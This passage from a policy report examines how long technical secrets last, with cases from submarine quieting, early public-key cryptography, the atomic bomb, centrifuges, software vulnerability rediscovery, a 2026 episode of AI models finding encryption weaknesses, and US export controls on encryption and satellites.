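- **Production records from Leningrad.** These could show which machine cut each propeller and which submarine received it.
- **Soviet design and budget papers.** If the navy made quieting a priority soon after receiving particular material from Walker, and cited it, his influence would be much clearer.

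American recordings could supply some of these measurements, but publishing them would reveal how well the Navy could hear. Until such records are available, the claim that Toshiba and Kongsberg made Soviet submarines quiet is too strong. The two companies probably helped with one of the last and hardest parts of quieting them.

### Sharing submarines within AUKUS

A government can also share submarine secrets deliberately. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under their 2023 plan, Australia is to buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and later build boats of a British design.

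Ordinary arms export rules would have required a long series of licences for this work. Since September 2024, an exemption in the American rules has let approved companies and agencies in the three countries exchange many controlled items without individual licences, though it excludes a list of technologies. The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025, and President Trump publicly backed the submarine plan that October. Australia has yet to receive a submarine, so the arrangement's ability to protect the secrets of Australian-owned submarines is untested.

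Three governments can try this because so few organisations need the information. Only a handful of countries build nuclear submarines, their navies are the only customers, and secrecy does not reduce any civilian industry's sales. Officials can therefore name most of the companies and people who should have access. They could not make such a list for a word processor, or for an engineering method that thousands of companies use.

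The Toshiba case exposes a weakness in this arrangement. The three allies can keep a propeller's design to themselves and still depend on a toolmaker in another country to refuse a rival's order. Nuclear submarines have no civilian market, but some of the tools for making them do. A large milling machine can also make propellers for merchant ships, and its manufacturer wants to sell it to as many shipyards as possible.

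Sharing a secret more widely also gives spies more people to recruit. If sharing a propulsor's design with two allies tripled the leakage rate in the earlier illustration, from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, the secret's expected life would fall from ten years to about seven. The United States might well accept this in return for allied submarines and shipyards. But a government can also lose secrets through its own cleared staff, as Walker's long spying career shows.

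### Chinese submarines and new ways of finding them

Stefanick judges that American attack submarines can detect Chinese and Russian missile submarines more easily than rivals can detect American missile submarines. The American boats patrol largely alone, with access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. China and Russia keep theirs closer to home, where aircraft, ships and other submarines can protect them.

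That pattern is only indirect evidence of how quiet Chinese submarines are. They also have to leave ports near American allies, so their commanders might stay close to home even if the boats were much quieter. Recordings of the submarines would settle the question, but a navy that has them has good reason to keep them secret, because China could use them to learn which sounds to eliminate.

Passive listening has become less effective against submarines in general. In 1986 Admiral Kinnaird McKee, the director of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, predicted that eventually nobody would be able to find a submarine "with anything". Stefanick reports that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking despite better sonar, and that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew hears the other. Better software cannot fully make up for quieter boats in a noisy ocean, because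 setting it to catch fainter signals also produces more false alarms.

Navies have therefore turned increasingly to active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo. A quiet engine or propeller doesn't protect a submarine from active sonar, so designers use coatings that absorb the pulse, much as aircraft designers use materials that absorb radar. As active sonar spreads, it becomes less important to keep a propeller's shape secret and more important to keep secret which frequencies a coating absorbs poorly.

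Stefanick expects new sensors and uncrewed underwater vehicles to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them over the next twenty years. A country can install and maintain this equipment more easily near its own coast than in a distant ocean, and a missile submarine can stay in those protected waters. Attack submarines, however, have to go close to an enemy's coast for some missions. An American submarine near China might have to evade fixed sensors, mines and uncrewed vehicles as well as Chinese ships. Active sonar could find it even if China never learned what its propeller sounds like.

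## How long secrets last: records of rediscovery and leakage

The earlier illustration of a secret's expected life used invented rates for leakage, rediscovery and exposure. Dates are known for a few real secrets, and researchers have counted how often other secrets got out. Historians can only date secrets that have come to light, so these cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are. For example, if an agency found an attack on a cipher in 1975 and still hides it, no history book includes it. Undetected thefts make secrets look longer-lived, because the owner still counts a stolen secret as safe.

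### Codes that two groups discovered

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for instance by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a matching private key to decrypt it.

James Ellis of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that two people could, in principle, communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical mathematical method. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one in November 1973, based on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. In January 1974, their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, by which time the public had been using the same methods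 for two decades.

The other long-hidden discovery was differential cryptanalysis, a method of attack in which a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. An IBM team knew of it by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted for civilian use. Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that IBM had designed DES to resist the method. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM kept its design criteria secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

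| Discovery | In secret | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (RSA), 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Under 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

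One likely reason for the difference is that outsiders could see the problem that public-key cryptography solves. Computer networks were spreading, but strangers who wanted to use them securely had no convenient way to share keys, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were looking for one. In the 1970s, few people outside government were looking for general attacks on modern ciphers, and they had few such ciphers to practise on. By 1990 there were many more academic cryptographers and more ciphers to attack.

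Knowing what to look for also helps. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method. Diffie and Hellman published the same idea in November 1976 without a practical encryption method, and the inventors of RSA had one by the following spring. Four discoveries, three of them closely related, are too few to test these explanations properly.

A government can also give a clue to a flaw by repairing it. In 1993 the US government published the Secure Hash Algorithm, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint so that a recipient can check whether anyone has altered the file. In 1995 it replaced the algorithm with a version that had one small extra step, and the NSA said only that this corrected a weakness. In 1998 two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on the original that did not work on the replacement. Anyone comparing the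 two versions could see where to look for the weakness, though nobody outside the NSA can be sure that Chabaud and Joux found the same one.

### The atomic bomb and the centrifuge

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of its atomic project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It covered the physics of fission and the main methods of separating uranium and producing plutonium, but left out the design of the bombs, including implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates.

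The project's rules for what Smyth could include came close to a test of rediscovery. Among other grounds, he could include a fact if competent scientists could deduce it from what they already knew, or if about fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Even under these rules, foreign governments could learn from the report which methods had worked and avoid spending money on some that had not.

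Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union much of what the Smyth Report omitted. He handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information.

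The Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951, which fits Holloway's estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the designers had learned from building the copy. But a saving of two or three years is small for such a complete leak. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium, and Fuchs's drawings could do little to speed up the mining.

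Secrecy about the gas centrifuge failed because it came too late. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall, so engineers can draw off gas richer in the kind of uranium that bombs need. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviets had captured during the war, helped develop a simple design in a Soviet laboratory. After his release he reproduced it at the University of Virginia. In 1960 the United States classified its centrifuge work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same, but an unclassified report by Zippe stayed in circulation.

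R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, found in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states had developed centrifuges with small teams and modest workshops, often without much foreign help. A simple centrifuge needs careful mechanical engineering but no rare scientific talent, so classification could not stop competent engineers from reinventing it. Kemp concluded that governments cannot rely on keeping the technology from other states, and should therefore pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

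Leaks also helped some programmes. A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran obtained drawings and parts in 1987 but did not announce its first enriched uranium until 2006. That delay calls for caution about Kemp's finding. A few working centrifuges are much easier to build than a plant with thousands, and controls on materials and parts may still slow the plant's construction.

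### How fast industrial technology leaks

Companies usually lose their secrets faster than governments do. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in thirteen manufacturing industries how quickly rivals learned about their new products and processes. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he reported that rivals typically knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information on how it worked within about a year of its development. Processes leaked more slowly than products, probably because a company sells its products but keeps its processes inside the factory.

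The information spread through employees changing jobs, suppliers and customers talking, conferences, patents, and rivals taking products apart. An average life of one year corresponds to a combined rate of about one a year in the expected-life formula. The figure is rough because Mansfield relied on companies' beliefs about their rivals, and a company may not notice a leak for some time.

Rivals who learned a secret still needed time and money to copy the product. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much as the original developer and took about 70 per cent as long, even with the original to study. The imitators were companies in the same industry that already had suitable factories and staff.

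### Counting software flaws that two parties found

Software offers much larger samples. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the program's maker, can keep it for spying or report it so it can be fixed. If others are likely to find the flaw soon, keeping it exposes the agency's own citizens for little gain. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how likely such early rediscovery is.

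*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used records of 207 zero-day exploits, which are programs that use undisclosed software flaws. A private group had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016. The study estimated that an exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before public disclosure. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile.

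Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9 per cent within 60 days and 20 per cent within 90.

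Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the samples. The flaws in RAND's sample came from specialists who wanted to use them for years, so they had reason to keep the ones that others would struggle to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws that people had reported to the makers of popular programs, some of whom paid rewards. Many people were searching the same code, often with similar tools.

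The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if somebody disclosed the flaw publicly, so they would have missed a foreign agency that found it and kept quiet. The other study counted duplicate reports to the manufacturer. But repairs also lowered that study's count, because manufacturers fix reported flaws and people then have little reason to look for them. Neither study measured how likely a particular adversary is to find a flaw, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to keep it secret.

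### Does AI speed up rediscovery?

AI systems could raise these rates by adding searchers. The owner of a model that can find flaws can run thousands of copies to examine many programs at once. If several companies train similar models on similar data, the models may also tend to find the same flaws.

In 2025, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had rediscovered a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google's threat intelligence had helped guide the agent's search.

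By late 2026 people in the industry were describing a much larger effect. *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, as expecting "two years of pretty scary disclosures" as AI uncovers old flaws. He thought models such as Anthropic's Mythos would eventually find all the long-standing flaws in software, which would make it safer. Prince was making a forecast, and he sells security services.

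The discovery of long-hidden flaws is good evidence that flaws are being found faster, but weaker evidence about rediscovery, which requires two parties to find the same flaw. Researchers could measure the change in rediscovery by repeating the Herr, Schneier and Morris count on reports from 2026 and comparing flaws found by people with flaws found by AI. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast as in RAND's stockpile, the chance that a flaw would stay undisclosed for a year would fall from 94 per cent to about 56 per cent.

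### The encryption warning of December 2026

In late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies could break the encryption that protects the internet. In *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, Otto (2026) reported that researchers had set up a group to assess such claims and that no public evidence confirmed a practical break.

On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on lattice cryptography that an unreleased model had found. Lattice cryptography underlies ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that are meant to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break the public-key methods RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The attack itself requires a quantum computer. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) explains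 that it beats existing methods only at key sizes much larger than those in use.

Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice the same day. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

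OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves on 5 December as the two companies responsible. In their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*, they confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. The table below lists what the companies and agencies had disclosed by then.

| Point | Public position on 5 December 2026 |
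|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately |
| Type of weakness | In the underlying mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet |
| Algorithms affected | Not named |
| Whether both found the same weakness | Not stated |
| When they found them | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Cost and speed of an attack | Not stated |
| Danger to the public | Not immediate, according to both companies |
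| NIST's post-quantum standards | Unaffected by these findings, according to both companies |
| Whether a rival government knows the method | Not stated |

Many outsiders suspect 256-bit elliptic curves, a common choice for securing websites. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several methods, including some widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. But the NSA does not say there that any of them is broken, and the government had not approved them for national security systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*. The guidance temporarily allows larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

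Prince was more cautious and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be vulnerable. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography researcher quoted in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, called a break of 256-bit curves a hypothesis and saw no reason to panic.

Wang (2026) suggests in a personal blog post, *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, that the NSA may have known of the weakness before the public did. Wang notes that in 2015 the agency dropped 256-bit curves from its approved list but kept 384-bit ones, and told suppliers not to spend heavily on moving to elliptic curves. If the NSA already knew of an attack, it stayed secret for at least eleven years, not much less time than differential cryptanalysis did. No official has supported this theory. The NSA gave progress in quantum computing as its reason at the time, and an agency worried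 about unknown attacks might choose longer keys without knowing of a specific one.

### Hiding the method and announcing the repair

The companies and the government are trying to get users to repair a weakness before adversaries learn how to exploit it. This is Swire's information-sharing case, in which disclosure would greatly help both attackers and defenders. The companies and the government have therefore kept the method within a small group and publicised only the repair. Cloudflare was among the companies briefed. The day before the warning, Prince had told Nolan that such results would have to be "very carefully shared with critical parties".

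This is easier when a repair is already public. NIST had already published its post-quantum standards, and governments had been urging people to adopt them because of quantum computers. The NSA had announced measures for national security systems on 1 October, according to its *News & Highlights*. Officials could therefore ask everyone to adopt the standards faster without explaining the mathematics.

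Anthropic did publish its lattice result, after first sharing it with the government and outside cryptographers. The result was of little use to attackers but could help cryptographers choose better designs. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan thought "unstructured" lattice designs looked more secure because of it, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

Even a careful warning gives rivals some information. A foreign laboratory now knows that there is something to find and that an AI model can find it, so it can justify using more computing power to search. The lists of which methods to remove and which to keep may also narrow the search, much as the repair to the Secure Hash Algorithm did. Without the warning, however, most organisations would have had little reason to speed up an expensive upgrade.

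How long the upgrade will take has to be compared with how long the secret will last. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare has brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). American and British authorities want quantum-resistant encryption in place by the start of 2031, according to WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*, an Associated Press report.

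Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for this kind of mathematics. As an illustration, the next table applies the older rates to three upgrade times, with each rate assumed to stay constant.

| Rate borrowed from | Secret survives 6 months | Survives 1 year | Survives 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's stockpile (5.7% lost a year) | 97% | 94% | 79% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris (20% lost a year) | 89% | 80% | 41% |
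| Mansfield's firms (average life of one year) | 61% | 37% | 2% |

A company that upgrades in six months has a fair chance of finishing in time even at the fastest of these rates, but an organisation that takes four years would probably be too late at the two faster ones. Wang expects a Chinese model to find any such result within months to a year, which is close to the bottom row or worse. His estimate is a guess, but two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that laboratories with similar models may not be far behind.

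The secret could also leak. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that recent break-ins at AI companies suggest thieves could take any code-breaking method the companies develop. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The safeguards may keep a customer from rediscovering the method with Claude or ChatGPT, but they cannot stop a foreign laboratory from using its own model. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

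Withholding the details has already caused confusion. The NSA described a "significant threat" on the same day that it joined two other government bodies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Both could be true if an attack is serious but either expensive or unfinished. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to prove ownership, fell by as much as 14 per cent the next day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to avoid repeating that week's mixed messages.

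Engineers also have to plan without knowing which encryption methods are weak. Some cryptographers recommend hybrid encryption, which combines a new lattice method with an older method in case either fails. If the undisclosed weakness affects 256-bit elliptic curves, a hybrid that uses such a curve would offer less protection if the lattice method failed. The engineers cannot check whether it does, although the people who know could advise them privately.

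Upgrading encryption cannot protect messages an adversary has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to decrypt later. If a foreign agency copied a diplomat's messages in 2025, it could read them as soon as it learned a practical attack on their encryption, even if the ministry had since replaced its whole system. The attack therefore has to stay secret for as long as the messages' contents matter, which could be decades.

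## What happened when encryption, satellites and other commercial technology were controlled

In December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of national security systems to adopt stronger encryption immediately, but thirty years earlier it was helping to keep strong encryption from foreign customers. The US government treated most encryption as a munition until 1996 and freed most commercial encryption products for export in 2000. It moved commercial satellites to the Munitions List in 1999 and removed most of them in 2014. These reversals let us compare what officials expected with what companies and foreign buyers did.

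The sample is skewed, though. Governments mostly rewrite the controls that cause trouble, and nobody has campaigned to free the submarine propulsor.

### How the encryption rules worked

A key of *n* bits is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers. An attacker who knows no better method has to try them one by one, so each extra bit doubles the work. American officials limited exports by key length, and many critics assumed they approved only encryption that the NSA could easily break.

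Until 1983 a company needed a separate State Department licence for every encryption export. The department then began moving some products to the Commerce list, where the government reviewed a product once and the company could go on selling it. Banks and American-controlled firms could usually get stronger encryption for their own use. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* traces how the limits for everyone else loosened:

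| Date | Keys that companies could export | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 40 bits | Mainly mass-market software |
| Late 1996 | 56 bits | The company had to promise to develop key recovery within two years |
| 1998 | 56 bits, or any length for insurers, health care and some other users | One review; no promise about key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any length | One review; seven countries excluded; licences for many sales to governments |

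From 1996, companies could export products with keys of any length if the products already had key recovery, meaning that someone keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list that year, but the change was smaller than it looked because he exempted encryption from the usual requirement to consider whether similar products were available abroad.

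A committee writing the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number was probably a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Months later an MIT student also needed eight days, but used a single computer that cost $83,000. That machine tried about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried them all in about two weeks:

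2⁴⁰ ÷ 830,000 per second ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

The same machine would have taken up to 2,700 years to find a 56-bit key. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a special machine that found one in less than three days. As computers improved, any fixed limit on key length protected customers less each year.

The rules also weakened products that had little to do with secret messages. Kerberos, a program that checks the identity of people logging in to a network, contained a little code for keeping messages confidential. To avoid breaking the rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part that checked identities. The National Research Council committee also heard from a multinational that had trouble getting permission to use encryption at a customer-support office in China because a Chinese company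 owned the site. Intruders broke in and apparently copied the office's computer files.

Some of the damage continued after the rules ended. The approved 40-bit programs also had to use short public keys, typically 512 bits or less, when two computers agreed on a secret. In 2015, fifteen years after the government stopped requiring these export-grade keys, researchers showed that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use them.

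### Daniel Bernstein and source code as speech

Encryption software is also text, so controlling its export raises a legal question that does not arise with a milling machine. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, a C program, and a set of instructions that restated the program in English. He wanted to publish all three, but the State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of them.

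Bernstein's program was in source code, which people can read but which another program must translate before a computer can run it. In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint on speech.

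The judges also found that the licensing system lacked the safeguards such a restraint needs. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. Applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal.

The government said it was regulating what the code could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. The majority replied that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this ability should not let officials license speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was closer to conduct, because most people use it to protect their messages and very few use it to express anything.

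Other courts split in the same way. In *Karn v. Department of State*, a federal court in Washington upheld the State Department's decision to block the export of a diskette of source code, although the department had allowed the export of a book containing the same code. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security might outweigh that protection.

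The Ninth Circuit never settled the question either. It withdrew its opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, and in January 2000 it sent the case back to the original three judges to consider the new export rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Commerce Department told Bernstein the following month that he could post his code online. A withdrawn opinion is not a binding precedent, so the case protects software less than its fame suggests. The opinion's reasoning would also be harder to apply to model weights, which nobody writes to explain an idea or reads to understand one.

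A foreign programmer could type or scan the book's printed code into a computer and get the program that the diskette rule was meant to keep in the country. The government saw this and reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the rules said that foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) tested this by updating a survey begun in 1993. The researchers searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and posted requests on newsgroups and mailing lists. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than at the end of 1997. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used algorithms that allowed longer keys than DES, the 56-bit standard.

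Hoffman and colleagues also repeated the story of Brokat, a German company, from a 1998 report by a government advisory committee. Brokat had hardly existed four years earlier. It offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers did, and it won half the European market for internet banking software. At most a tenth of its revenue came from encryption. The American limit may therefore have reduced American companies' sales of banking software as well as encryption.

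Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. They asked readers of a popular security blog and newsletter for suggestions, published a draft for correction, and then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the foreign products, 44 per cent were free and 34 per cent were open source. Such projects can move easily between countries. When the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt stopped working on it in 2014, other programmers continued versions of it in France, Germany and Tanzania.

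The 2016 survey was about whether an American law requiring backdoors could work, so it provides little evidence about the export rules of the 1990s. Both totals are minimums, because neither team could find every product. The surveys count titles, so a program with ten users counts as much as one with ten million. Schneier and colleagues judged quality mainly from marketing material, and the Commerce Department and the NSA had warned in a 1996 study that foreign products could be less secure than advertised. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, helped pay for the 1999 survey.

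Schneier and colleagues write that the earlier survey showed the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption. A count of foreign products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many foreign companies would have made without the controls. They might even have made fewer, since the American limit created an opportunity for companies like Brokat.

### The intelligence value of delay

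American officials had a better case than these counts suggest, because they were trying to delay the spread of strong encryption, not stop it. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council committee that their agencies would inevitably be able to intercept less in the long run. Reviewing exports also let officials learn in detail how commercial products worked and influence their design.

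An agency that intercepts huge amounts of traffic benefits when ordinary software does not encrypt by default, because most people then do not encrypt, even if anyone who wants to can. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose program from a foreign company that had encryption built in. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and they said that making separate products for home and abroad was not feasible. A limit on exports could therefore affect most of the world's software, including the versions that Americans used.

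The National Research Council committee concluded that American export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. But major powers tended to make their own codes, which the controls could not weaken. Few Americans encrypted their messages either, though no law stopped them, so the low use abroad must have been partly due to lack of interest. For the same reason, the committee doubted that abolishing the controls would be enough to create a market abroad for American encryption products.

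So the surveys and the intelligence officials were measuring different things. The Corson panel would have asked whether the United States was the only source. It was not the only source of encryption programs in the 1990s, but in 1996 it was nearly the only source of popular software with encryption built in. That advantage was temporary, and the government could use it only by making American companies' products worse.

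The rules of 2000 stopped restricting encryption exports by default but kept some control over sales to the customers who mattered most. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

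### Satellites

Foreign supply undermined the American control on communications satellites, even though satellites can't be downloaded like software and only a few companies in the world can build a large one.

In the mid-1990s, American satellite makers helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets. Members of Congress feared that the advice would also improve Chinese missiles, and Congress moved commercial satellites to the Munitions List in the defence authorisation act for 1999. The Bucy task force would have recognised the worry about sharing expertise, but the new rule also restricted the satellites and their parts, even when they were sold to allies.

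Moving an item between the lists makes a big difference to its seller. According to the National Research Council in 1996, the State Department could take as long as it liked over an arms licence, refuse it on general grounds, and ignore whether foreign suppliers offered a comparable item. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for a refusal, and take foreign supply into account. A Canadian or French company that wanted an American satellite now had to go through the stricter system because of a dispute about China.

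European manufacturers began to design satellites without the controlled American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free". Buyers could launch these satellites on Chinese rockets without US approval. The rule encouraged foreign companies to find or develop substitutes for the American components it was partly meant to protect.

American companies certainly lost market share, but estimates of the loss vary widely. Merton's article in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) gives a much larger figure than Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno give in *Hard Then, Harder Now*:

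| Source | Earlier American share | American share in 2005 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard Then, Harder Now* | 63% in 1998 | 41% | 22 points |
| The Foreign Service Journal | 73% in 1995 | 25% | 48 points |

The two figures for 2005 differ by 16 points, so they presumably measure different things, such as orders and revenue. The larger fall also starts four years before the rule took effect. Satellite makers compete for few contracts, so their market shares can change sharply from year to year. In a year with twenty orders, each order is five percentage points. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after the rule began, and European companies might have gained market share even without the rule.

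Both sources attribute the fall to the export rule. But Merton adds that the American share later recovered to about 50 per cent, mainly because of other policies on commercial space ventures. If those policies could raise the share by 25 points, something besides the export rule could also have lowered it. A more convincing estimate would compare similar contracts, such as whether American companies lost more sales among customers who wanted a Chinese launch than among those who did not.

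In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites and their parts back to the Commerce list, which loosened the controls on exports to other countries. It kept the ban on exporting them to China, the country that had prompted the restriction.

### Software for breaking into computers

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control spyware, which some companies were selling to repressive governments. The new entry covered the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

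Security researchers objected that defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Suppose a researcher in Berlin finds a flaw in an American company's program. To prove that the flaw is dangerous, the researcher may have to send the company a working attack, which a spyware company could also use. If the researcher needs a licence to send it, criminals who already know about the flaw can keep exploiting it while the application is pending.

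Bromley and Maletta explain that complying with controls on software and technical knowledge can require people to record every email that contains a controlled item and check the nationalities of everyone at a presentation. Unlike a lone researcher, a large arms company has staff to do this.

After the American objections described earlier, the members revised the entry in 2017. It still covers tools for creating and delivering intrusion software, but it now refers to tools for the "command and control" of such software instead of tools for operating or communicating with it. The members also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. This comes close to Swire's information-sharing case, since people who can repair a flaw can learn about it. But the exemption depends on the sender's purpose, which an official cannot discover by examining the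 file. The Bucy task force distrusted buyers' promises about how they would use a computer, and a dishonest seller of attack techniques could make similar promises.

### CoCom's forty-five years

There is a longer record for CoCom, the allies' Cold War export control committee, which lasted until 1994 and covered goods including computers, telecommunications, machine tools and power equipment. The Dartmouth political scientists Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it in *Hard Then, Harder Now*.

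First, control lists grow. Civilian technology supports military power, so officials can nearly always find a reason to add an item. American presidents also used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for its conduct, and members of Congress attacked officials who seemed lax. Industrial equipment that had seemed harmless became a political issue when the Soviet Union used trucks from a factory with Western equipment in its 1979 invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers, which *The Economist* pointed out anybody could buy in a thousand places. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives companies in allied countries more reason to break the rules.

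Lind and Mastanduno's second lesson is that controlled goods get through, so how well controls work depends largely on what the buyer can do with the goods. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. CoCom members asked for thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

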